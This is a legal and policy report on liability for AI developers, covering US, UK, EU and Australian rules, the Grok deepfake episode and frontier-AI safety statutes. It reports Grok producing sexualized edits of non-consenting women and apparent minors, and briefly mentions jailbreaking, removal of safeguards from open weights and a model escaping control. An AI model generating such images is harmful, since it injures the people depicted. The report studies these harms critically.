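Senator Dick Durbin's AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*, 2025) would create a federal product-liability claim against AI developers. Congress has not passed it, but Senator Marsha Blackburn included a version in her March 2026 draft AI bill, according to FPF. Under Durbin's bill, a claimant alleging careless design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that omitting it made the system "not reasonably safe". This test closely follows the Third Restatement. The claimant would not need to prove an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", which might apply to an app that exists only to make something harmful.

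The bill would also make a developer strictly liable for a defective system that was unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use or misuse, even if the developer had taken "all possible care". The alternative-design test refers to the bill's careless-design claim and does not mention this strict-liability claim, so it is unclear whether the test applies to both. If it does, strict liability adds little in design cases. If it doesn't, claimants would have a reason to choose strict liability to avoid the test, and courts would have to decide for themselves what makes a design defective.

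Durbin's bill is clearer about terms of use, which developers could not use to waive victims' rights or unreasonably limit liability. Compliance with safety regulations would count in a developer's favor but would not rule out a defect. A developer would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification, though an open-weight developer would have to show that its own design had not contributed.

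California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, is much narrower. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame another person, such as a fraudster who used the system.

### Liability without a reasonable-steps defense

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published two model bills for state legislatures. The milder one, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would classify frontier models as products and treat their outputs as part of the product, which would avoid Conway's distinction between an app and the ideas in it. To decide whether a model was defective, a court would consider factors such as testing, monitoring and whether its safeguards were "reasonably robust" against foreseeable jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions).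 These are mostly the same reasonable steps that a court would consider in a negligence case. But if a developer could not produce its test results and other safety records, the court could assume that they were unfavorable.

The bill would also reverse the New York rule about safety guards. A developer could not avoid liability by blaming a modification that it "knew or should have known the release would enable", a category that includes most retraining of open-weight models.

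The Future of Life Institute's other bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would treat developing and releasing frontier models as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Developers would be liable for resulting harm however reasonable their precautions. The institute argues that care cannot eliminate the risk, that a few companies profit from creating it, and that no victim could absorb or insure against the losses.

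The fraud filter illustrates the economic argument. At a 10% yearly chance of a $20 million fraud, a developer who always had to pay for the loss would expect to pay $2 million a year without the filter. With the filter, it would spend $1.5 million and still expect to pay $0.8 million for fraud, a total of $2.3 million. It would leave the filter out, as the Hand formula allows, but it would pay for the frauds instead of leaving the hospitals to bear them. If the product earned only $1.8 million a year before those payments, the developer would have to raise its price, find a cheaper safeguard or withdraw the product. Under negligence, it could keep selling the product because it had acted reasonably.

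Strict liability also spares the court from estimating the 10%. The developer has to make that estimate itself, and it has a reason to be honest because it will pay for its mistakes. Van der Merwe and colleagues identified a perverse incentive in negligence law not to measure risks, and strict liability removes much of it.

The reply is that the developer would pay for all the harm but collect only part of the benefit. Suppose honest customers get $5 million a year more in value from the writing assistant than they pay for it. Withdrawing the product would then prevent $2 million of expected fraud but destroy far more value. A developer selling to businesses might recover some of the difference by charging more, but one that gives its weights away cannot. It also cannot monitor users or withdraw the model when somebody finds a new danger.

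The bill's thresholds address some of this objection. It would apply only to developers that had used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run, and it exempts universities, so it would not affect most open-source programmers. It defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or major disruption of critical infrastructure. Neither the hospital's fraud nor Tumbler Ridge on its own would qualify, but the bill adds up the deaths that one developer's models cause over twelve months. A company with hundreds of millions of users could reach 100 through separate suicides and murders, if families could prove causation in each case. The bill would then cover deaths from ordinary chatbot use as well as single disasters such as a bioweapon attack.

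The bill's treatment of modified models is harder to defend. Someone who downloaded a frontier model and removed its safeguards would be exempt unless he was a frontier developer himself, while the company that trained the model could be liable for the resulting harm. He might still face a negligence claim, but he is unlikely to have much money. The institute would say that this is why the company should pay. A company considering whether to publish its weights would reasonably conclude that for five years it could be liable for what strangers anywhere did with them, and might keep them private. Whether that is good or bad depends on how dangerous the model is. The bill's restriction to models capable of catastrophic harm is meant to account for this.

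Strict liability may also be weakest against catastrophic attacks, where the institute most wants it to work. A company cannot pay more than it owns, and an attack that killed thousands of people could bankrupt almost any developer, so the threat of paying for an even worse attack adds little deterrence. Hyperdimensional argues that managers tend to set such extreme risks aside instead of investing to prevent them, and suggests that collective insurance, like the nuclear industry's, may be a long-term solution. The institute's bill does not require developers to carry insurance. Requiring it would make money available for victims and give insurers a reason to inspect a developer's safeguards before anything went wrong, but insurers would first have to price a risk that nobody has yet measured.

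## Sexual deepfakes: Grok and openly released image models

In late December 2025, xAI gave users of the social network X a new way to edit photos with its chatbot, Grok. A user could type an instruction under any photo on X and get back a realistic edited version, according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into sexual deepfakes on X*. The person in the photo did not have to agree. Users were soon asking Grok to undress women and children, and Grok's account posted many of the results publicly.

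xAI had merged with X earlier in 2025, so one business trained the model, built the editing tool and ran the network on which the images spread. It could see every request and change the safeguards whenever it liked. The developer of an open-weight image model can do neither.

### How many images

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok's account posted from December 29 to January 8. It used an AI classifier to find sexualized images and had people check the ones that seemed to show children. About 65% of the sample was sexualized, which implies about 3 million sexualized images in all, or 190 a minute. In the sample, 101 sexualized images appeared to show children, which implies about 23,000 in all. Because that count is so small, sampling error alone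 gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

The group counted people in swimwear or underwear as "sexualized", and the group did not look at the original photos or the users' instructions. Some of the 3 million were therefore pictures that adults had made of themselves, or edits of photos that were already revealing. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) describes all 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material. The count does not support this description, because a picture of a child in a bikini may not meet the legal definition.

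*The New York Times* also estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days were sexualized images of women. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that the research group AI Forensics started earlier, examining 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from December 25 onwards. The group also examined 20,000 of Grok's images and found that just over half of those with people in them showed the people in minimal clothing. Even if the true total was half the lowest estimate, sexual images would still have been one of the tool's main uses.

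### What xAI changed, and when

| Date in 2026 | Change | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| About January 3 | X warned users that it would punish illegal requests | Everything |
| January 8–9 | Grok's account on X made and edited images only for paying subscribers | Subscribers could continue, and anyone could use the separate Grok app |
| January 14 | Grok's account stopped editing real people into revealing clothing, for all users; X also blocked such images in countries where they are illegal | The separate app and private chats still produced some |

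Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes the warning, which put responsibility on the user. According to the *Times*, the subscription requirement sharply reduced the number of images. It also gave X payment details for the people making them, but paying customers could still make the same pictures.

The January 14 restriction came nine days after the UK regulator first contacted X and about three weeks after the tool's launch. A company that can block a whole category of edits that quickly could almost certainly have blocked it before launch. The burden would also have been small, because some honest users, such as a swimwear shop editing its catalog, would have lost only a convenience.

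Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photos of themselves and colleagues. Grok kept producing sexualized images even when they told it that the subject had not consented, a finding repeated in The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). It did so for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. The later fixes therefore show that xAI could have prevented the mass public posting of these images, but not that it could have stopped every such image.

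The reporters also gave the same or similar prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which refused. These refusals are better evidence of what was feasible than xAI's own January fixes, because the competitors' safeguards existed when xAI launched its tool. The refusals are also evidence of an industry custom that helps the victims' case. American plaintiffs could use this evidence to prove negligence, whereas they generally could not use xAI's fixes.

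xAI would also find it hard to call the misuse unforeseeable. In August 2025 it had launched a "spicy" mode for making adult videos, and *The Verge* reported that the mode had produced topless videos of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. Vergnolle cites reporting, based on internal documents, that the team responsible for preventing Grok's most serious harms had two or three members for most of that year.

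### Ofcom and "proportionate measures"

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on January 12. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to take "proportionate measures" to prevent people from encountering the most serious illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. They must also reduce the time such content stays up, as Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) sets out. What is proportionate depends on the risks the platform has identified and on its size and capacity, so the test resembles the Hand formula applied by a regulator. Ofcom can fine a company up to the greater of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, without proof that a particular image caused a particular loss.

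A platform must also assess the risk of illegal content, and again before making a significant change to its service. X's risk assessment records from December 2025 are therefore important in the Grok case. If X assessed the editing tool before launch and saw the danger, Ofcom can ask why it went ahead without a filter. If X made no assessment, that is itself a breach. According to Ofcom, platforms don't have to send it their assessments unless it formally asks, so normally nobody outside X would have read any assessment of the tool before the images appeared.

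Ofcom sent X legally binding requests for information the week after opening the case. In February and March, its researchers also tested X and Grok using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert. X had already changed its safeguards by then, so the tests show how the changed versions worked.

On October 14 Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and complaints. It had found that unverified accounts could sometimes see pornography on X. X fixed the fault, which Ofcom said was not directly related to the Grok reports. The investigation remains open, and Ofcom has not issued even a provisional finding that X broke the law.

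The Act contains a safe harbor. If a platform takes the measures that an Ofcom code of practice recommends for a duty, the law treats it as having complied with that duty. A platform may choose other measures if it can justify them. The codes do not cover the separate duty to assess risk, so a platform that follows every recommendation could still be liable for launching a tool without assessing its risks.

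How much this protection harms the public depends on what the codes contain. Ofcom's (2026) examples in January were accessible complaints procedures, enough trained moderators, and systems for taking illegal content down quickly. These measures make sense for pictures that users upload from elsewhere, but they are much less useful when the platform's own software produces 190 sexualized images a minute, because moderators can only delete what the model has already made. A code that recommended nothing about the generator would protect a platform that had failed to restrict it, even though that was the cheapest precaution.

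Ofcom has been adding to the codes. In September, Ofcom (2026) told companies they had weeks left to put in place measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. In November, it announced stronger rules on child abuse images (*Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online*, 2026). Updating a code takes less time than passing a new statute, but these changes came eight months or more after the flood of sexual deepfakes.

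The Act leaves a bigger gap for developers, because it mainly regulates search engines and services where users share content with each other. Ofcom (2026) therefore said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok app. If a man uses the app to digitally undress a colleague and emails the picture, he may be committing a crime, but xAI has not breached the duty to take proportionate measures. Data protection law may fill part of this gap. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator, is investigating both X and xAI, including whether they built appropriate safeguards against harmful images made from people's personal data.

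### The European Commission and systemic risk

The European Commission opened its own case on January 26. Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act require very large platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services diligently and adopt reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to mitigate them (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). A platform must also assess a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) says the investigation will examine whether X assessed Grok before launch and sent the Commission the report.

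Because the risk at issue is "systemic", the Commission can ask whether X had a sensible process for a risk that affected millions of people, whereas a court hearing a negligence claim would ask whether better safeguards would have prevented the image of a particular woman.

X's published record looks weak. Vergnolle found that none of its three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One report described child abuse images as a "highly adversarial area" but still rated their spread a low risk. Vergnolle looked at how the companies and their software were connected and concluded that Grok was either part of X or closely enough related to belong in the reports, though X might argue that it was a separate service. If the Commission accepted that argument, a platform could keep its most dangerous feature out of the assessment by giving it a different name and corporate owner.

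The European Commission has not announced a decision on Grok, but its preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements, on December 3, suggest what evidence it finds persuasive. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission objects that Meta identified the risk in four annual reports while the risk stayed largely unchanged. It also lists measures Meta could take, such as verifying advertisers, training reviewers and sharing warning signs with banks. On that approach, a good risk report does not excuse weak safeguards. X may have failed at an earlier stage by not writing about the risk at all.

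The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover. But these duties apply to X as a platform, and would not apply to a developer whose model runs only in other companies' products. The EU has since banned AI "nudification" tools under its AI Act, and the ban took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the existing one.

### California and the private lawsuits

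California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on January 14. Two days later he sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented, and show within five days what it was doing to address the problem. He relied on the state's criminal law, its unfair competition law and a statute on sexual deepfakes that the legislature had strengthened effective January 1. Under that statute, a company can be liable if it knowingly facilitates or "recklessly aids or abets" the disclosure of such images. Recklessness is harder to prove than a lack of reasonable care, because it generally requires that the company knew about the risk and disregarded it. After the first public complaints, xAI could no longer say it was unaware of the risk, and its position on that point became worse each day.

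Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in January. She said Grok had made sexual images of her, including one based on a photo taken when she was 14, and argued that Grok's design was unreasonably dangerous. Other plaintiffs have brought class actions. Vergnolle cites one complaint alleging that xAI did not use "industry-standard guardrails", and a separate accusation that it trained Grok on child abuse images. Neither allegation has been proven. The first is much easier to test because anyone can compare Grok with its competitors, whereas only xAI can show what was in its training data.

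These plaintiffs avoid some of the problems that the Tumbler Ridge families face. Grok made the harmful image itself, so there is little doubt that it contributed to the harm. The user supplied a photo and an instruction, but as in *Bouck v. Meta*, the company's software produced the result, which weakens a section 230 defense. The harder questions are whether humiliation and distress count as damage, since they are not physical injuries, and whether a court will blame the tool's design for a user's deliberate choice. Competitors already used safer designs, which should help the plaintiffs on the second question.

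A takedown law would have helped these victims only after the images were posted. The federal Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request, but platforms did not have to comply with that requirement until May 2026. Even if it had already been in force, each woman would have had to find and report the images while Grok made more.

### Australia's rules for services that make or distribute models

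The UK and EU duties depend on there being a platform. Australia has regulated further up the supply chain, with binding rules for AI services that can make the worst material and for sites from which people download models. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, set these rules in its *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024), which took effect on December 22, 2024, a year before the Grok episode.

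The rules on image generators apply to any "high impact" generative AI service, meaning one capable of producing material such as child abuse images or the most explicit pornography. A service leaves this category if its controls make the risk "immaterial". This safe harbor is unusual because a company must actually reduce the risk to qualify, and a published policy would not be enough.

A service that stays in the category must at a minimum:

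- prevent its AI features from generating child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material
- test its models regularly for that risk, and promptly adjust them afterwards
- detect child abuse material automatically in training data, prompts and outputs
- make its output distinguishable as AI-generated.

Elsewhere the standard requires "appropriate" action. Whether an action is appropriate depends on how far it would reduce the risk, and whether it is proportionate to the danger and to the service's scale and reach. Australian law uses the phrase "reasonable steps" for a different duty, keeping children under 16 off social media, but "appropriate" serves a similar purpose here. eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards Regulatory Guidance* (2025) describes the rules as based on outcomes, so companies can choose their own methods, and says that enforcement generally targets systemic failures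 rather than isolated incidents. A developer should therefore face little risk of enforcement if its filter misses one cleverly disguised request, but much more if it never tested the filter.

The standard deals with child exploitation, terrorism, serious crime and drugs, so many deepfakes of adult women fall outside its strictest rules. It also treats a company that supplies a trained model for businesses to build into their own products as low risk, with few duties beyond giving information to eSafety. The deployer therefore has to prevent misuse, even though the developer may be the only one able to retrain the model.

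Sites that distribute models must apply the standard through their contract terms, which must require uploaders to have taken "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people will use their models to make child exploitation or pro-terror material. If a site learns that an uploader has broken this term, it must enforce the term, and in court it has to produce evidence of what it did. If it learns that people are using a model to make such material, it must take appropriate action, such as restricting access, even if the uploader did nothing wrong.

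### GitHub and Hugging Face

In May 2025 eSafety told GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that it appeared to be breaking these rules, according to emails in eSafety's *Log 200 Document Set* (2026). eSafety's main example was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight image model from 2022. Research indicated that people had used the model to make child abuse images and that its training data had included such images. eSafety wrote that the original might no longer be on GitHub, but that the same model or a very similar one was still there.

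GitHub answered that it was a place for code, with a limit of 100 megabytes on ordinary files, and that distributing models was not one of its purposes. It also said that it could not detect misuse because it did not run the models. eSafety replied that distribution need only be one of a site's purposes, that users could upload a model in several files, and that a model's supporting code counted too. eSafety may be right about the definition, but GitHub's point about detection is serious, since a download looks the same whether the person wants to make a film poster or an abuse image. A site that hosts models without running them can do little more than respond to reports, check descriptions and remove models with a known history.

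Gorwa and Veale (2023) anticipated the difficulty in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, pointing out that AI systems can both "contain" content and serve as open-ended tools. A site can delete a picture because the picture itself is illegal, but whether it should delete a model depends largely on how people use it.

eSafety had more success with Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing AI models. It had warned the company that Australians were downloading models and using them to make child exploitation material, some of it depicting real children. In November 2025 eSafety announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms, so that everyone who uploads a model must take steps to minimize that kind of misuse. If Hugging Face does not enforce the new terms, eSafety can ask a court for a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

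Changing the terms takes little effort, however, and the evidence since then is not encouraging. In July 2026 a European watchdog found that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain request, and that only 3% had any moderation (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). The new terms are about children and terrorism, so this does not prove a breach, but a tool with no moderation is unlikely to have a good safeguard against undressing a 15-year-old. eSafety could check whether Hugging Face enforces the terms by asking how many uploaders it has questioned and how many models it has removed, much as the court did with Cox's terminations.

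Under a 2026 act, Australia's eSafety can now also order the removal or blocking of apps and websites "predominantly designed or used" to make fake nude images, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*. That should cover dedicated nudify sites, but not a general image model that most people use for other things.

### What a developer can do before releasing weights

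xAI could repair its mistake in January because it still ran the model. An open-weight developer has to get it right before release.

A developer can start with the training data. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found that LAION-5B, a public dataset of the kind used to train Stable Diffusion, linked to more than 1,000 confirmed child abuse images. Any developer should now check for known abuse images, because matching software exists and the images are illegal to possess. But removing them is not enough, because a model that has learned what naked adults look like and what children look like can combine the two.

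A stricter developer would remove all nudity from the training data. Stability AI did roughly this for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. Users complained, partly because the filter had also discarded many harmless pictures of people, and the company loosened it within weeks. Many people kept using version 1.5. Filtering therefore reduced the model's quality and did little for safety while the unfiltered version remained available.

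The best evidence that filtering can survive tampering comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying how they filtered the training data. They removed material useful for biological weapons by searching for suspicious terms and then running a classifier on the flagged documents. This added less than 1% to the computation used in training. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about dangerous biology, and the team saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

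O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it, whereas refusal training and other safeguards that developers add later had typically failed within a few dozen steps. If a developer can get that much extra protection for 1% of its computing bill, it will struggle to explain in court why it did not filter its training data.

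The study has important limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. The models were small, and the test questions are only a proxy for the ability to make a weapon. Filtering also removes facts better than it removes behavior.

In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford removed individual words and phrases about medicine from the training data, instead of whole documents, and found that filtering worked better as the models grew. On medical text, their largest filtered model performed only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The trend is encouraging, although that model was still smaller than O'Brien's and medicine is only a stand-in for something dangerous.

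Filtering training data is probably less effective against sexual deepfakes than against biological misuse. An attacker needs a great deal of text to teach a model virology, but far fewer pictures to teach an image model about bodies. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt found nearly 35,000 downloadable add-ons that adapt image models to depict a particular person, 96% of them targeting women. Users had downloaded the add-ons almost 15 million times, and making one could take as few as 20 photos and 15 minutes on a home computer. The results of filtering out pathogen data should not reassure anyone about images until somebody runs the same experiment on an image model.

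A developer can run that experiment on its own model by attacking it before release. In August 2025, OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and found that they still fell short of o3, a model it already offered through its own servers. This is a much better test than checking whether the released version refuses, since refusals are the first thing a criminal will remove. But if every developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than existing ones, the general level of danger can rise a little with each release.

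Making child abuse images is a crime even in a test, which further complicates checking whether an image model can produce them. In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting authorized testers run such checks. Elsewhere, a developer can test separately whether a model produces nudity and whether it produces realistic children, and treat a model that does both as dangerous.

Staged release helps reveal misuse that testers did not think of. OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in four sizes over nine months in 2019, holding back the largest while it looked for abuse. Running a model on the developer's own servers before releasing its weights is better, because the developer can see the requests. If xAI had planned to publish the weights of Grok's image model, three weeks on X would have shown it what people would do with them. Giving weights to a few trusted researchers is less reliable.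 Meta tried this with its LLaMA model in 2023, and somebody leaked the weights within about a week.

Licence terms are the weakest of these measures. Stable Diffusion's licence bans using the model to exploit or harm minors, but a term like this would do little to stop a criminal. Licences are more useful against businesses, because they would let a developer demand that a commercial nudify site stop using its model. A developer that never makes such demands should get little credit for having the term.

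### Should open release carry a lighter duty or a heavier one?

People who want a lighter duty for developers of open models can point to Grok. The worst surge of sexual deepfakes on record came from a hosted model that its developer fully controlled, not from an open one. Most people who typed a request to Grok under a stranger's photo would never have installed image software. Open models also have benefits that their developers cannot charge for, such as privacy, cheaper products and independent safety research. A developer that cannot see or stop a user is also less to blame for what that user does, particularly if the user had to retrain the model first.

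The argument that alternatives already exist is even stronger. Thousands of copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its descendants are already circulating. If a new model is no better at making nude images than they are, withholding it would hardly reduce the number of victims.

The case for a heavier duty on open models is that nobody can recall them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flaw in a safeguard leads to 100 abusive images a day. A company that hosts the model and fixes the flaw in two weeks has allowed 1,400 images. If it had published the weights and people used them for three years, the total would be 109,500, or about 78 times as many. A pre-release test with the same chance of finding the flaw would therefore prevent, on average, about 78 times as many images when the release is open. A lighter duty would also reward developers for giving up the ability to monitor users and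 fix mistakes.

The second argument is more convincing for a model that can do something new. Ordinary negligence law can account for both arguments without a special rule for open weights, because a release that can't be undone increases the expected loss, while equally capable models that are already available reduce the harm a precaution would prevent. A small team releasing an image model similar to many others would mainly have to check its training data for abuse images. A company releasing the first open model that makes undetectable fake videos of anyone from a single photo should have to filter the data, test the model by attacking it, and run it on its own servers for a while before releasing the weights. If a few hours of retraining could restore the dangerous ability, reasonable care might require the company to keep the weights private.

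## From California's vetoed SB 1047 to published safety frameworks

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic misuse. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but do not specify how much care is enough. In the framework, the developer describes which severe risks it tests for and what it will do about them.

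### The duty in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before releasing one, the developer would have had to "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards" against critical harms that the model might cause or materially enable. The developer could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

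Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model committing what would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The hospital's $20 million loss would have fallen far below the threshold, but the bill would have covered an attacker who shut down a state's power grid by following a model's precise instructions.

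The duty extended to copies that other people had altered, such as by removing safeguards. Anyone who retrained a model on a large enough scale became the developer of a new one, but below that threshold the original company remained responsible. A company planning to publish weights would therefore have had to consider what other people could do to them. The bill also required developers to be able to shut down only the copies of their models that they controlled.

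SB 1047 would have required the developer to write a safety protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework, before training began. The protocol had to describe the tests for critical harms, including harms that might follow from later modifications, and the conditions for a shutdown. Its requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed them. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked this every year, and a senior executive would have signed an annual statement of compliance.

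If the state accused a developer of carelessness, the bill made four considerations "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of the protocol
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models
- how rigorously the developer investigated, documented and managed the risks.

Under SB 1047, a developer whose safety protocol matched its competitors' would have had a stronger case, but not a conclusive one, just as following industry custom helps a defendant in an ordinary negligence case. The bill would also have counted careful investigation of risks in a developer's favor, which would have given developers less incentive to avoid measuring them.

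The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the market price of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only if the violation had caused injury, property damage or theft, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could seek an injunction even if none of these had happened.

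### The arguments and the veto

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said it would mostly require large companies to do safety testing they had already promised. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Anthropic, after winning several amendments, said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. An earlier draft required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, which critics thought nobody could give. The blogger Zvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, pointed out that "reasonable care", which replaced it, is already the default standard in common law.

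The bill would still have added to negligence law by applying before any harm occurred. A negligence suit usually comes afterwards, when a company that has enabled a biological attack may be unable to pay for the damage. The bill would also have established that developers owe a duty to take care against other people's misuse, at least for the worst harms. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, courts have yet to decide whether developers owe such a duty.

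OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate catastrophic risks because they concern national security. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected that no developer can predict every use of its model, and that companies would stop publishing weights if they were held responsible for other people's modifications. The bill did not require developers to predict every use, but her worry about open models was reasonable, because the more easily strangers could remove a model's safeguards, the harder it would have been for its developer to argue that it had been careful in releasing the weights.

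Newsom wrote in his veto message of September 29, 2024 that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. That objection suits a deployer better than a developer, since someone asking for help with a nerve agent is dangerous whether he uses a hospital's software or a homework app. The objection about size is stronger, because computing power is a crude measure of danger, but the law Newsom signed exactly a year later uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

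### SB 53: publish a plan and follow it

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose final report in June 2025 shaped the next bill. A July 2025 committee analysis from the California State Assembly called that bill "light-touch" and noted that it did not prescribe particular standards for developers' safety plans. Legislators then removed a requirement for annual audits starting in 2030. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later Assembly analysis.

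The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how they approach ten subjects, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, applying safeguards, using outside evaluators and protecting unreleased weights. A developer could write in its framework that it uses outside evaluators when it thinks they would help.

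SB 53's opening findings state that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but the law does not require them to do so. A company must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model. If the assessment finds a serious danger, SB 53 forbids the release only when the company's own framework does.

SB 53 also covers less misuse than SB 1047 would have. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition would therefore exclude an attack in which a criminal closely supervised a model while it helped him disable a power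 grid.

### How New York's bar on unsafe releases disappeared

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), known as the RAISE Act. Under the bill, a large developer could not deploy a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill also required appropriate safeguards and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

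SB 1047 addressed downstream misuse more directly than any of the laws that followed. Harm by another person would have counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, better security or better safety procedures. These conditions summarize most of the law of negligence and design defects, and would have given courts a workable test for a biological attack by one of a model's users.

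Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after lawmakers agreed to amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. The amending law, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), replaced the original text with one modeled on SB 53. This removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases and the test for harm caused by other people. The amended act keeps the original provision that a developer may argue that someone else was responsible.

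The final act is still somewhat stronger than California's law. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days, and their frameworks must describe their methods "in detail". A new office in the state's financial regulator can write rules and consider requiring further disclosures. That power could make frameworks more informative, but it does not obviously let the office decide how safe a model must be.

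### Illinois and its auditors

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. The act repeats most of the California and New York requirements and adds an annual independent audit. The auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

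| Law | Main duty | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Take reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | 72 hours | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Appropriate safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million | March 19, 2026; amended eight days later |
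| RAISE Act as amended | Publish a framework and follow it | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish a framework, follow it and pay for an audit | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |

All three laws in force or about to take effect use California's thresholds for computing power, revenue and catastrophic risk. They also require developers to tell the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that the federal government may challenge the California and New York laws, because an executive order by President Trump tells agencies to contest state AI rules they consider too burdensome.

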